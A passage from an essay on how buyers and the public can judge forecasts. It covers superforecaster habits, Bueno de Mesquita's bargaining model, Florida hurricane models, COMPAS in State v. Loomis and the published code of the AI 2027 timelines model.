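IARPA scored the probabilities without considering the reasons for them. Superforecasters explained their forecasts to teammates, but an explanation may leave out the last step. Hickman, who forecasts with the group Samotsvety, recommends in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024) that forecasters break a question into parts in several ways and average the results. Her last step is to "go with your gut." One of her colleagues describes getting better at forecasting as "feeling epistemic feelings with more nuance." This resembles Polanyi's idea that we know more than we can tell.

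A method that anyone can follow doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. In September 2022 Hickman listed the ways in which Xi Jinping could stop being head of China's Communist Party by the end of the year, such as death or retirement, and gave each a small probability. Together these left a 72% chance that he would stay, while the average forecast on the same site was 94%. Xi stayed, so Hickman's Brier score on that question was 0.08 and the crowd's was 0.004. Every step of her calculation was visible, but she had no good way of estimating the probabilities of the many unlikely events she had listed.

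Superforecasters therefore earned trust mainly through their scores. Without scores, a user can still look for habits that correlated with accuracy in the tournament. The last column of this table shows how often, between two randomly chosen forecasters, the one with more of a given trait would be more accurate, assuming bell curves.

| Trait | Correlation with accuracy | More accurate of two |
|---|---|---|
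| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 66% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Score on a pattern-reasoning test | 0.23 | 57% |
| Score on political knowledge tests | 0.18–0.20 | 56% |
| Open-mindedness, by questionnaire | 0.10 | 53% |

These figures come from Mellers and colleagues, who also found correlations with accuracy of 0.30 for working in a team and 0.17 for training. All these measures combined had a correlation of 0.64, though the researchers note that it would be lower on new data. Past accuracy alone can have a higher correlation. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.75 between forecasters' scores on two random halves of the questions, although leaderboard ranks were much less stable from season to season.

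Frequent updating looks like the best habit to check for in large part because of how the tournament scored forecasts. It averaged each person's score over every day that a question was open, so people who kept revising got credit for using later news. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other traits still mattered. The shipping manager needs an answer by Friday, so she would gain little from knowing that a forecaster will revise it often. Atanasov and Himmelstein also report that people who revised in small steps were more accurate than people who made large jumps, with a correlation of about 0.45 even on new questions.

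When the tournament's forecasters rated themselves as foxes or hedgehogs, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.09, much weaker than in the 2005 book. The rating came from a single question, which is a crude measure, and few people may know which kind they are. Tetlock has said that commitment to updating and self-improvement, which he calls "perpetual beta," predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and found none.

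Knowledge of a subject helps a little, but it can also get in the way. Hickman describes Marc Koehler, a former American diplomat who had worked on China for years. He did well enough in the tournament to become a superforecaster, but he did badly on questions about China and much better on Africa, which he had never worked on. His forecasts about China improved only after he worked on his biases.

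Forecasters' written reasons also give some indication of accuracy, even if they don't reveal how a person reached the number. In two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who mentioned comparable past cases in their explanations were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32. Explanations that focused on the future were associated with worse forecasts. The manager could therefore check whether the superforecaster's paragraph includes how often past strike threats have closed a port. If it does, that is a mildly good sign, and she can verify the frequency.

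### Public figures without a scored record

Many influential people make predictions that nobody has scored. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong, has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2022 he criticized the forecasters on Metaculus for moving their predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier after the release of Gato, a single AI system that could play games and handle language, suggesting that they should have anticipated it. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, accused him of claiming a great record without having made forecasts that anyone could compare with those on Metaculus.

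Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the Good Judgment Project's evidence three years earlier, replied that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed this, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied." But Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky had hardly any record. He thought his own forecasts about advanced AI were better than Metaculus's too. He wouldn't claim a better record, though, because he had made few scored forecasts, expected to do worse on other subjects, and knew that most of the AI questions wouldn't resolve for years.

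Some participants tried to reconstruct a track record from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate about AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had predicted that AI would be able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could learn from ordinary writing. Language models have clearly proved him wrong. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that the main dispute was whether a small group could build an AI that quickly took over the world. By 2022 the leading projects cost billions of dollars, which in his view counted against Yudkowsky. Another commenter, habryka, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released its language model GPT-2.

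Ten months later, Zack Davis counted almost 300 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his position, but added that he had also expected large teams to make progress. The exchange under Jotto999's post shows how hard it is to score people after the fact. The debaters had not attached probabilities and deadlines to their main claims, so each reader could choose which remarks to count and how heavily. Davis warned that judging whose worldview looks "less surprised" by events is too subjective to count as a track record.

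Yudkowsky's defenders also argued that some models of the world yield few short-term tests. Someone might understand why a technology will eventually transform the economy without knowing which products will appear next year. If so, a mediocre score on a forecasting site, or no score at all, is weak evidence about whether the long-range theory is true. This is a fair defense of holding an unusual view, but not of telling other forecasters that their methods don't work, because that claim is a comparison and needs forecasts from both sides.

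It also leaves the listener with only the argument to judge. People who know the subject can do that. Kokotajlo thought it reasonable for everyone else to defer to Metaculus over Yudkowsky or himself. But in 2022 Metaculus had no track record on the arrival of advanced AI either, only on other questions.

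## How have buyers checked proprietary forecasting models?

Buyers of forecasts seldom check them. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner complain that companies and governments pay heavily for forecasts but spend little or nothing on measuring their accuracy. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow, then an army statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes."

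The CIA was more careful with a model built by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, the political scientist who objected to Tetlock's choice of experts. It compared the model's forecasts with those of its own analysts, and the model has since been famous for being right 90% of the time.

### A model of political bargaining

The model predicts where a negotiation will end. The user first turns the issue into a scale, such as the number of years before a new rule takes effect, and lists everyone who will try to influence the decision. Each player gets three numbers, for position on the scale, influence, and salience (how much the player cares about the issue). In *The Predictioneer's Game*, a talk about his book of the same name, Bueno de Mesquita (2009) explains that the position is what players say they want, because their private wishes are too hard to know. To illustrate salience, he asked his listeners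 to imagine leaving the talk to take a call from President Obama. In the CIA's work, specialists on the country or issue supplied the numbers.

One published example concerns how long European governments would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by the Australian defense researchers Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reprints its inputs.

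| Government | Preferred delay (years) | Influence | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 0.16 | 80 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.08 | 80 |
| Denmark | 4 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 0.03 | 20 |
| Greece | 7 | 0.08 | 70 |
| Belgium | 7 | 0.08 | 40 |
| Ireland | 7 | 0.05 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.16 | 90 |
| France | 10 | 0.16 | 60 |
| Italy | 10 | 0.16 | 60 |

For each pair of governments, the software calculates whether either would gain by challenging the other. If Germany challenges France, the model treats France's salience of 60 as a 60% chance that France resists and a 40% chance that it gives in at once. If France resists, the winner depends on each side's support, with each government weighted by its influence times its salience. Germany's side, which wants four years, has a total weight of 24.8, and France's side, which wants ten, has 33.6. The other three governments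 are halfway between and favor neither side. Germany would therefore win 24.8/58.4, or about 42%, of the contests in which France resists. Its overall chance of getting its way is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.42, or about 65%.

The software compares this gamble with leaving France alone, in which case France may stay where it is or drift toward the middle of the group. Germany challenges France only if it expects to do better by challenging. After the software has done this for every pair, each government accepts one of the proposals it has received and moves, and the next round begins from the new positions. The forecast is the position where the bargaining ends, which here was a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to accept longer talks. They actually settled on 8.83 years.

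A simple baseline forecast, the average of the starting positions weighted by influence times salience, is 7.4 years. The bargaining calculation came closer to the actual outcome. But Bueno de Mesquita's 1994 account gives the forecast and the outcome together, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence for it.

### The CIA's 90 percent

The 90% figure comes from Stanley Feder, a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council for 20 years. In a 2007 profile published by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita was a senior fellow, Feder says the agency tried the model on scores of issues before anyone knew the outcomes. The questions the CIA has released include what policy Egypt would adopt toward Israel, whether a wage dispute could bring down the Italian government, and who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. Bueno de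 Mesquita says the years in which the agency asked them are still classified. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how uncertain each outcome was at the time, or what a simple baseline would have predicted.

Feder compared forecasting to archery. A forecast hit the target if it pointed in the right direction, and the bull's-eye if it was exactly right. The famous 90% is how often the model's forecasts hit the target, and the analysts who supplied its inputs hit the target just as often.

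| Forecaster | On target | Bull's-eye |
|---|---|---|
| Model | about 90% | about 60% |
| Analysts who supplied its inputs | about 90% | about 30% |

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green concluded in 2002 that the model and the analysts had done equally well. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had ignored the bull's-eyes. The bull's-eyes are better evidence for the model, since all its information came from the analysts. They are also unlikely to be luck. If the CIA tested 80 unrelated issues, the difference between bull's-eye rates of 60% and 30% would be about four standard errors.

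The definition of a bull's-eye is a bigger problem. Feder said that the analysts' reports were vague even when they were right, and a vague report can hardly count as exactly right. The model always gives a point on a scale, so some of its advantage may come from how the analysts wrote rather than what they knew. Feder also reported that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model proved right. This would be strong evidence if they disagreed often, but the published summaries don't say how often they did. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, admits that the meaning of the 90% figure is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. He also puts the number of cases at more than 1,700, far more than the "scores" that Feder mentioned.

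The model's most famous success is a 1984 forecast about Iran. Bueno de Mesquita predicted in a political science journal that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead the country after Khomeini's death, and five years later they did. The Hoover Institution's profile describes Rafsanjani as an obscure junior cleric and notes that Khomeini had already chosen a different successor. *Criticism of Bueno de Mesquita's Theories* (2011), a hostile website, cites the influence ratings in the 1984 article, which Iran experts had supplied. Out of a total of 100, the experts gave Rafsanjani's group 11.3 and Khamenei 10.7, but Khomeini's chosen heir only 0.1. The New York Times had also reported in 1982 that most politicians in Tehran expected the two men to share power with that heir. Because the experts already considered both men powerful, the correct forecast is weak evidence that the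 bargaining calculation added anything.

Companies had less evidence for judging the model than the CIA did. In 2007 Bueno de Mesquita's consulting firm charged at least $50,000 for a project with two issues, and he said its clients' legal settlements were on average 40% better than their lawyers had thought possible. That comparison depends on the lawyers' guesses, since nobody knows what the same client would have settled for without the model. The firm also kept its current client list confidential.

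### Tetlock's challenge

Tetlock reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's book in *Reading tarot on K Street* (2009). He found the record impressive and praised him for keeping score of his forecasts, which few social scientists do. But he pointed out that a 90% hit rate could come from easy questions, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix, and that anyone can predict every war by always predicting war. Beating individual experts is also easy, because a simple average of their opinions often does it. Tetlock wanted open competitions between different methods, with the results published in peer-reviewed journals.

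Bueno de Mesquita agreed with this standard and argued that he had already met it. Journals and academic books had accepted hundreds of forecasts from his models and others before anyone knew the outcomes. Publication fixes the wording and the date, so the forecaster can't revise a prediction later. But a reader who wants a track record still has to find all the forecasts, including the failures, and score them.

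He also tested a newer version of his model against a baseline. Using data from 1980, the model forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year until 2008. The baseline assumed that every country would keep its 1980 score. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the whole scale.

| Forecast | 1981–1990 | 1991–2000 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 16% | 20% | 19% |
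| No change since 1980 | 8% | 26% | 29% |

The baseline was twice as accurate in the first decade, and the model was better after that. This was a backtest, a test on events that have already happened. The data stopped in 1980, but Bueno de Mesquita knew when he designed the test that many countries had become democratic after the Cold War. He did publish the inputs for every country, so others can check the calculation.

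### The European Union comparison

The open competition that Tetlock wanted already existed for one subject. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Thomson and colleagues tested several bargaining models on 162 issues the European Union had decided. Rival models did better than Bueno de Mesquita's older one. In the same project, Christopher Achen found that none of the complicated models clearly beat the weighted average of the governments' starting positions. That average is the baseline that gave 7.4 years in the car example.

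Bueno de Mesquita's explanation was that European governments constantly negotiate and trade favors, while his model assumes that players may coerce each other. He tested his new model on the same data and reported separate results for the issues he thought suited it. The new model needs a fourth input, flexibility, which measures how strongly a player prefers reaching agreement to holding its position. Experts had estimated flexibility for only nine issues.

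| Issues | Average error, new model | Average error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with all four inputs | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9% | 19.4% |
| All 162 | 22.8% | 22.5% |

On the full set, the new model was no better than the weighted average. He had a theoretical reason for singling out the 37 issues, but he chose them after the outcomes were known. The lead on the nine issues was only 2.9 points, and errors typically varied by 8 to 10 points from one issue to the next, so the lead could easily be luck.

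The nine issues also show how much the model depends on its inputs. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' flexibility estimates with the same middling value for everyone, the model's average error rose from 8.9% to 21.9%, almost twice the error of the weighted average. A buyer checking one of the model's forecasts therefore has to check the experts as well as the software.

In Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), he writes that he would be happy to enter the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project later won, but doesn't know whether its questions will suit his method. The method needs a scale of possible outcomes and a list of players with their positions. It can handle yes-or-no questions, which many of IARPA's were, but he finds them uninteresting because they leave no room for compromise.

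### Rebuilding the model from its descriptions

Bueno de Mesquita has not published the code of his older model, because his former firm owns it. He told the New York Times that his papers and books contain enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close to it. When Scholz and colleagues tried, they found that his publications used inconsistent notation and formulas, and that no single one explained the whole method. They had to correct what they took to be errors and guess the meaning of at least one term he had never defined.

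They first tested their version on the car emissions example. Bueno de Mesquita had published diagrams that place each government in one of four quadrants, depending on who expects to gain from a challenge. The rebuilt model put the governments in the same quadrants as the published diagrams for Belgium and France. Its results for the Netherlands did not match the published Netherlands diagram, but its results for Luxembourg did, so they concluded that the published diagram was wrong.

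The forecasts matched less well. The original model gave 8.35 years at first and then settled at 9.05. The rebuilt model gave 8.4 after the first round and 9.9 after each of the next four, then fell to 7.4 and rose to 8.8 and then 9.6. Because the rebuilt model never settled, its forecast depends on when the user stops it.

The results also depended on the assumed chance that a rival stays put if left alone. Scholz and colleagues got their match by setting it to 100%. With 50%, the default in Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 paper, Greece and Belgium moved to different quadrants. When they tried a second published example, from 1997, their results were very different from his with either setting. They may have misunderstood the model, or his descriptions may have left something out. They concluded that it was too early for others to adopt the model. They couldn't examine his method of interviewing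 experts because he had never published it.

Buyers now have other ways to examine this kind of model. Bueno de Mesquita put versions of his newer one online, so people can test it on their own questions without seeing the code. KAPSARC (2015), a Saudi energy research center, released a free toolkit whose code anyone can read. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) uses the toolkit to study energy reform and describes the toolkit's bargaining model as similar to Bueno de Mesquita's 1997 version. But similar models may not be equally accurate, so a buyer would have to test the toolkit separately.

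### Florida's hurricane models

Florida homeowners can't avoid the hurricane models that help set their insurance premiums. These models simulate many thousands of years of storms and estimate the damage to each insured building. Most belong to private companies that treat the details as trade secrets. In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models insurers could use to justify their home insurance rates.

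The commission sends a team of specialists to the modeling company's offices, where they can read the code and question the people who wrote it. The team includes a meteorologist, a structural engineer, a statistician, an actuary and a computer scientist. The company also publishes a long technical description, but the commission can discuss trade secrets in closed meetings, so homeowners have to rely on the reviewers for the parts they can't see.

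The reviewers check whether the simulated storms resemble historical ones and whether the predicted damage matches insurers' actual losses. They also examine how much the results change when the inputs change. These checks can expose coding errors and implausible assumptions that might not affect a company's track record for decades.

But reviewers can test the models only against hurricanes that have already happened. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic loss a 1 in 200 chance each year when the true chance is 1 in 100. A century without such a loss has a 61% chance if the annual risk is 1 in 200 and a 37% chance if it is 1 in 100. A quiet century would therefore make the mistaken model look slightly better, and even one catastrophe would be only modest evidence against it. Reviewers also share the scientific beliefs of their time, so they may accept an assumption that later turns out to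 be false. As a partial safeguard, Florida paid Florida International University and other institutions to develop a public model, which gives regulators a second estimate to compare with the private ones.

### Models that banks buy

Banks buy models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance that made each bank responsible for checking the models it used, including those from vendors. Banks were to ask vendors for evidence of how they had developed and tested a model, and for a clear account of its limitations.

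The guidance accepted that vendors might not let banks see the code, and told banks in that position to rely more on tests that don't require it. A bank could compare the forecasts with another model's, or change one input at a time. For example, it could raise an applicant's debts to see whether the predicted chance of default went up. It was also supposed to check the predictions against what happened to its own customers, because a model that works for a vendor's typical client may fail for a bank that lends mainly to farmers. The guidance also told banks to plan for losing access to a vendor's model.

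Under this arrangement, the bank sees what the vendor agrees to show, and government examiners assess how well the bank has checked the model. A serious error can still get through. A bank that tests a model of loan defaults during several prosperous years learns little about how it will perform in a recession. Comparing two models doesn't help if both were built on data from the same prosperous years. And if many banks buy the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, even if each checks it carefully.

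### A secret score in court

The person affected by a forecast may have much less power to investigate it than a bank does. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, the proprietary program that estimates the chance of another arrest. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

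In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS scores without knowing how the program had calculated them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. He had seen the scores and could check the facts behind them, which came from his own answers and his public criminal record. But Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the weights secret, and neither Loomis nor the judges saw them. A defendant who could correct a wrong number of past arrests therefore still couldn't find out whether the program gave arrests too much weight.

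The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores had to include warnings that the method was secret, that the scores described groups of similar offenders rather than individuals, that some studies had raised concerns about the program's treatment of minorities, and that nobody had completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin. A judge who reads these warnings has reason to be careful, but cannot learn from them how far to adjust a particular score or in which direction.

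Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a serious problem in the case. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

Two months before the ruling, the news organization ProPublica had shown that outsiders could test COMPAS without knowing its formula. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Of the people COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe disputed the conclusion that the program was biased. Wisconsin's corrections department also used COMPAS and could have compared its own scores with later arrests.

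## What does seeing the method add to a good record?

ProPublica tested COMPAS using only its scores and the outcomes. A buyer with enough forecasts and outcomes could test any forecaster this way without asking about the method. Some philosophers and economists think this is the right way to judge forecasts even when the method is available.

### The case for relying on the record

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. She can listen to their arguments, but these rest on claims she can't check, and the more persuasive expert may only be better at debating. She can count how many other experts take each side, but a hundred followers who just repeat their teacher's opinion add no evidence for it. Credentials only help if she has reason to trust whoever awarded them. Goldman thinks past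 success may be her best evidence. His example is an astronomer who predicts a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only specialists can assess the prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that date will be able to see whether it was right.

*Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a similar argument. The best expert on a subject may well be more accurate than the average forecaster. But a policymaker who can't tell which expert is best will probably end up with an average one, while public scores make it easy to find the best forecaster. Its two authors run a research consultancy and one co-leads Samotsvety, so they gain if policymakers agree.

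The economist Milton Friedman defended a stronger view in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are. We could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that he solves the equations of motion before each one, even though he doesn't. On this view, the shipping manager shouldn't care if the consultant's model treats dockworkers as perfect calculating machines, as long as its strike forecasts beat a simple baseline.

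In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Other treatments that doctors believed in had a convincing mechanism but later failed in trials. If medical theories are this unreliable, insisting on a system that doctors can understand may mean choosing a less accurate one, which would harm patients. London still wants developers to test a system's accuracy on a specific task, and hospitals to use it only for that task.

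London's condition is hard to meet outside medicine. A hospital may see thousands of similar patients a year, but the manager's port may have faced only five strike threats in a decade.

### What the record leaves out

In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that Friedman's rule is like telling a buyer to judge a used car only by driving it. If she knew how the car would perform on every future trip, she would have no reason to open the hood. But she has only taken a short test drive, and under the hood she might find a worn belt that could fail on a later trip.

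A case from the 1990s shows how seeing a forecast's method can reveal a danger that its record does not. Researchers were building models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In 86% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network assigned the higher risk to the one who died, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. But another team had trained a set of readable rules on the same data, and one rule said that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the forecast to send asthmatics home, they would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

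The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, but its accuracy on past patients did not reveal the danger. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers chose the less accurate logistic regression because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. London could reply that a careful trial on new patients would have exposed the problem, and it probably would have, but the rule exposed it before any asthmatic went home.

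The method also matters to people who want to change the outcome. IFP quotes the superforecaster Michael Story, who recalls the British government adviser Dominic Cummings saying that explanations of how the virus spread were more useful to him during the pandemic than forecasts. Officials could use those explanations to work out what to do. The manager can use a 30% chance of a strike to decide whether to book space at another port. If she also knows that the main obstacle is a dispute over automated cranes, she can follow those talks or ask the port authority to postpone the cranes.

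To contest a forecast about themselves, people such as Eric Loomis need to see the method behind it. A good average record wouldn't have helped him, because a program can be accurate across thousands of defendants and still be wrong about an unusual one.

### Forecasts published without reasons

Even forecasters who are willing to explain themselves often publish little more than a number. In 2024 Good Judgment Inc. reported what 50 superforecasters thought about the origin of Covid-19. It said they had used base rates (how often similar events happened in the past), scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but it didn't specify which base rates or evidence. Readers couldn't find out why ten of the 50 disagreed with the majority.

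Tournaments need dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters, so contestants do better by spending an hour on each of 40 questions than a week on one. Some top forecasters spent longer preparing a public talk about a single question than they usually spent on a question with a large prize.

The lack of reasons matters most where a track record can't show whether a forecast is accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who worried that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and superforecasters who doubted it. The doubters put the probability at about 0.1% at the start and 0.12% at the end. If events to which they give 0.1% really have a 1% chance, about 300 independent questions of this kind would have to resolve for there to be a 95% chance of seeing even one such event. No one has a record like that on catastrophes, so a reader who wants to know whether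 0.1% is too low has to examine the reasons.

FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, wants forecasters to publish their facts with sources, their arguments, and a small model whose numbers the reader can change. For example, the manager's 30% could come from a three-step model.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Contract talks fail | 60% |
| Members then vote to strike | 80% |
| The strike then closes the port before the end of March | 62.5% |
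| All three | 30% |

If she hears on Thursday that the talks have failed, she can replace the 60% with 100% and get a new forecast of 50%, without going back to the forecaster. If she knows that the union has never lost a strike vote, she can raise the 80%. She still has to judge whether each number is sensible. Hickman's forecast about Xi Jinping was just as easy to follow, but it was much less accurate than the crowd's.

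### Can a readable model be as accurate?

Rudin argues that a readable method is often as accurate as an opaque one, at least when the data fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and when they do, she expects at least one of them to be simple. The three rules that matched COMPAS are one example. Another is a model that Caruana and colleagues later built from the pneumonia data. It shows the effect of each factor as a curve, and it was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. Doctors could see the curve for asthma and correct it.

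Rudin's expectation is not a guarantee. In the M5 competition, a 2020 forecasting contest, 5,507 teams predicted Walmart's daily sales. The winners averaged many models, each built from large numbers of decision trees, and nobody could follow the calculations by hand. Their forecasts were about 22% more accurate than the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. But only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark, so a buyer who picked a team at random would probably have been better off with the simple method.

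Rudin's argument helps the shipping manager less than it would help a judge. The evidence about a strike is mostly in news reports and union statements, not in a table, and nobody can trace the steps of the models that read text well.

### Finding errors in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, one of the most widely read forecasts of recent years, gave outsiders an unusual chance to look for errors. The nonprofit AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks. It tells the story of AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier thought it reasonable for most people to defer to Metaculus instead of him. Nobody could have a track record of predicting superintelligence, because it had never happened before, but the project published the code of the model behind its dates and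 offered to pay people who found mistakes.

The model predicts when AI companies will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any programming task their best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. In early 2025 the horizon for 80% success was about 15 minutes. The model gave a 45% weight to a curve on which the horizon takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

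4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore doubles endlessly within only 45 months, at which point it is infinite. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out in June 2025 that this happens whatever the starting point. If AI systems could only do tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds, the curve would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes, and then one more month to reach infinity.

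The project defended the curve in its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It argued that anyone who assumes a lower starting point should also assume a slower first doubling, because the difficulty of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. It also argued that an infinite horizon makes sense if it means that an AI is better than people at tasks of every length. The team admitted that its thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped in April, but concluded that the curve deserved more weight.

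This part of the dispute is about judgment, and neither the published code nor the data could settle it. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The project agreed that many different curves fit the data.

titotal also found a plain bug. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. Halfway between, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. The project had meant to apply this kind of averaging only to the part of the factor above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. The published version therefore made research accelerate too early. titotal noticed the problem by running the formula backward, which gave factors below 1 for earlier years, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

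Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The fix, together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid the two critics $500 each.

Without the code, no outsider could have found the bug, and no track record would have exposed it in time. But publishing code only helps if someone with enough skill and patience reads it. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader describes running the same code before titotal did. That reader distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero, but missed most of the other faults. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the way to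 get criticism this good is to post a long wrong answer and then listen.

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, mainly because of better modeling and not new evidence. It also warns that many of the model's numbers are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable numbers in the new model and finds that one of them, which controls how quickly the doublings speed up, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Its alternative model has eight numbers and took about 15 hours to put together. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later conceded the point about the curve, listing the disagreement over its shape among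 the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and added two other methods.

The dates have moved several times, although the forecasts don't all concern the same event.

| Forecast | Event | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, as published | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| Same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025, new model | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
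| April 2026, Kokotajlo | AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026, all the update's authors | AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the date Kokotajlo gave in April 2026 was itself a revision from late 2029. The forecast from November comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They moved their forecast to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

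The original date may therefore prove closer to the truth than the corrected one. If so, someone who looked only at the record would credit the April 2025 model with a good forecast, while someone who had read the code would know that a bug had helped produce the date and would be slower to trust the model's next answer. Removing a mistake makes a method sounder, but it doesn't guarantee that the method's next forecast will be more accurate.

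The project has also begun to build a record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first-year predictions with events and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but the predictions were public and specific enough for anyone else to grade.

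### Do people use forecasts better when they see the method?

Finding bugs takes experts. Most people who receive a forecast only decide whether to accept, adjust or ignore it. Researchers have tested whether seeing more of the method or the record helps them decide well.

Seeing a model's record can make people judge it too harshly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting how well business students had done from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice forecasts and saw its errors. Everyone then chose whether to earn a bonus from the model's forecasts or from a person's, usually their own. Across the studies, people's forecasts had between 15% and 97% more error than the model's. Yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not,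 even when they had seen it do better than they did. Apparently, they forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's.

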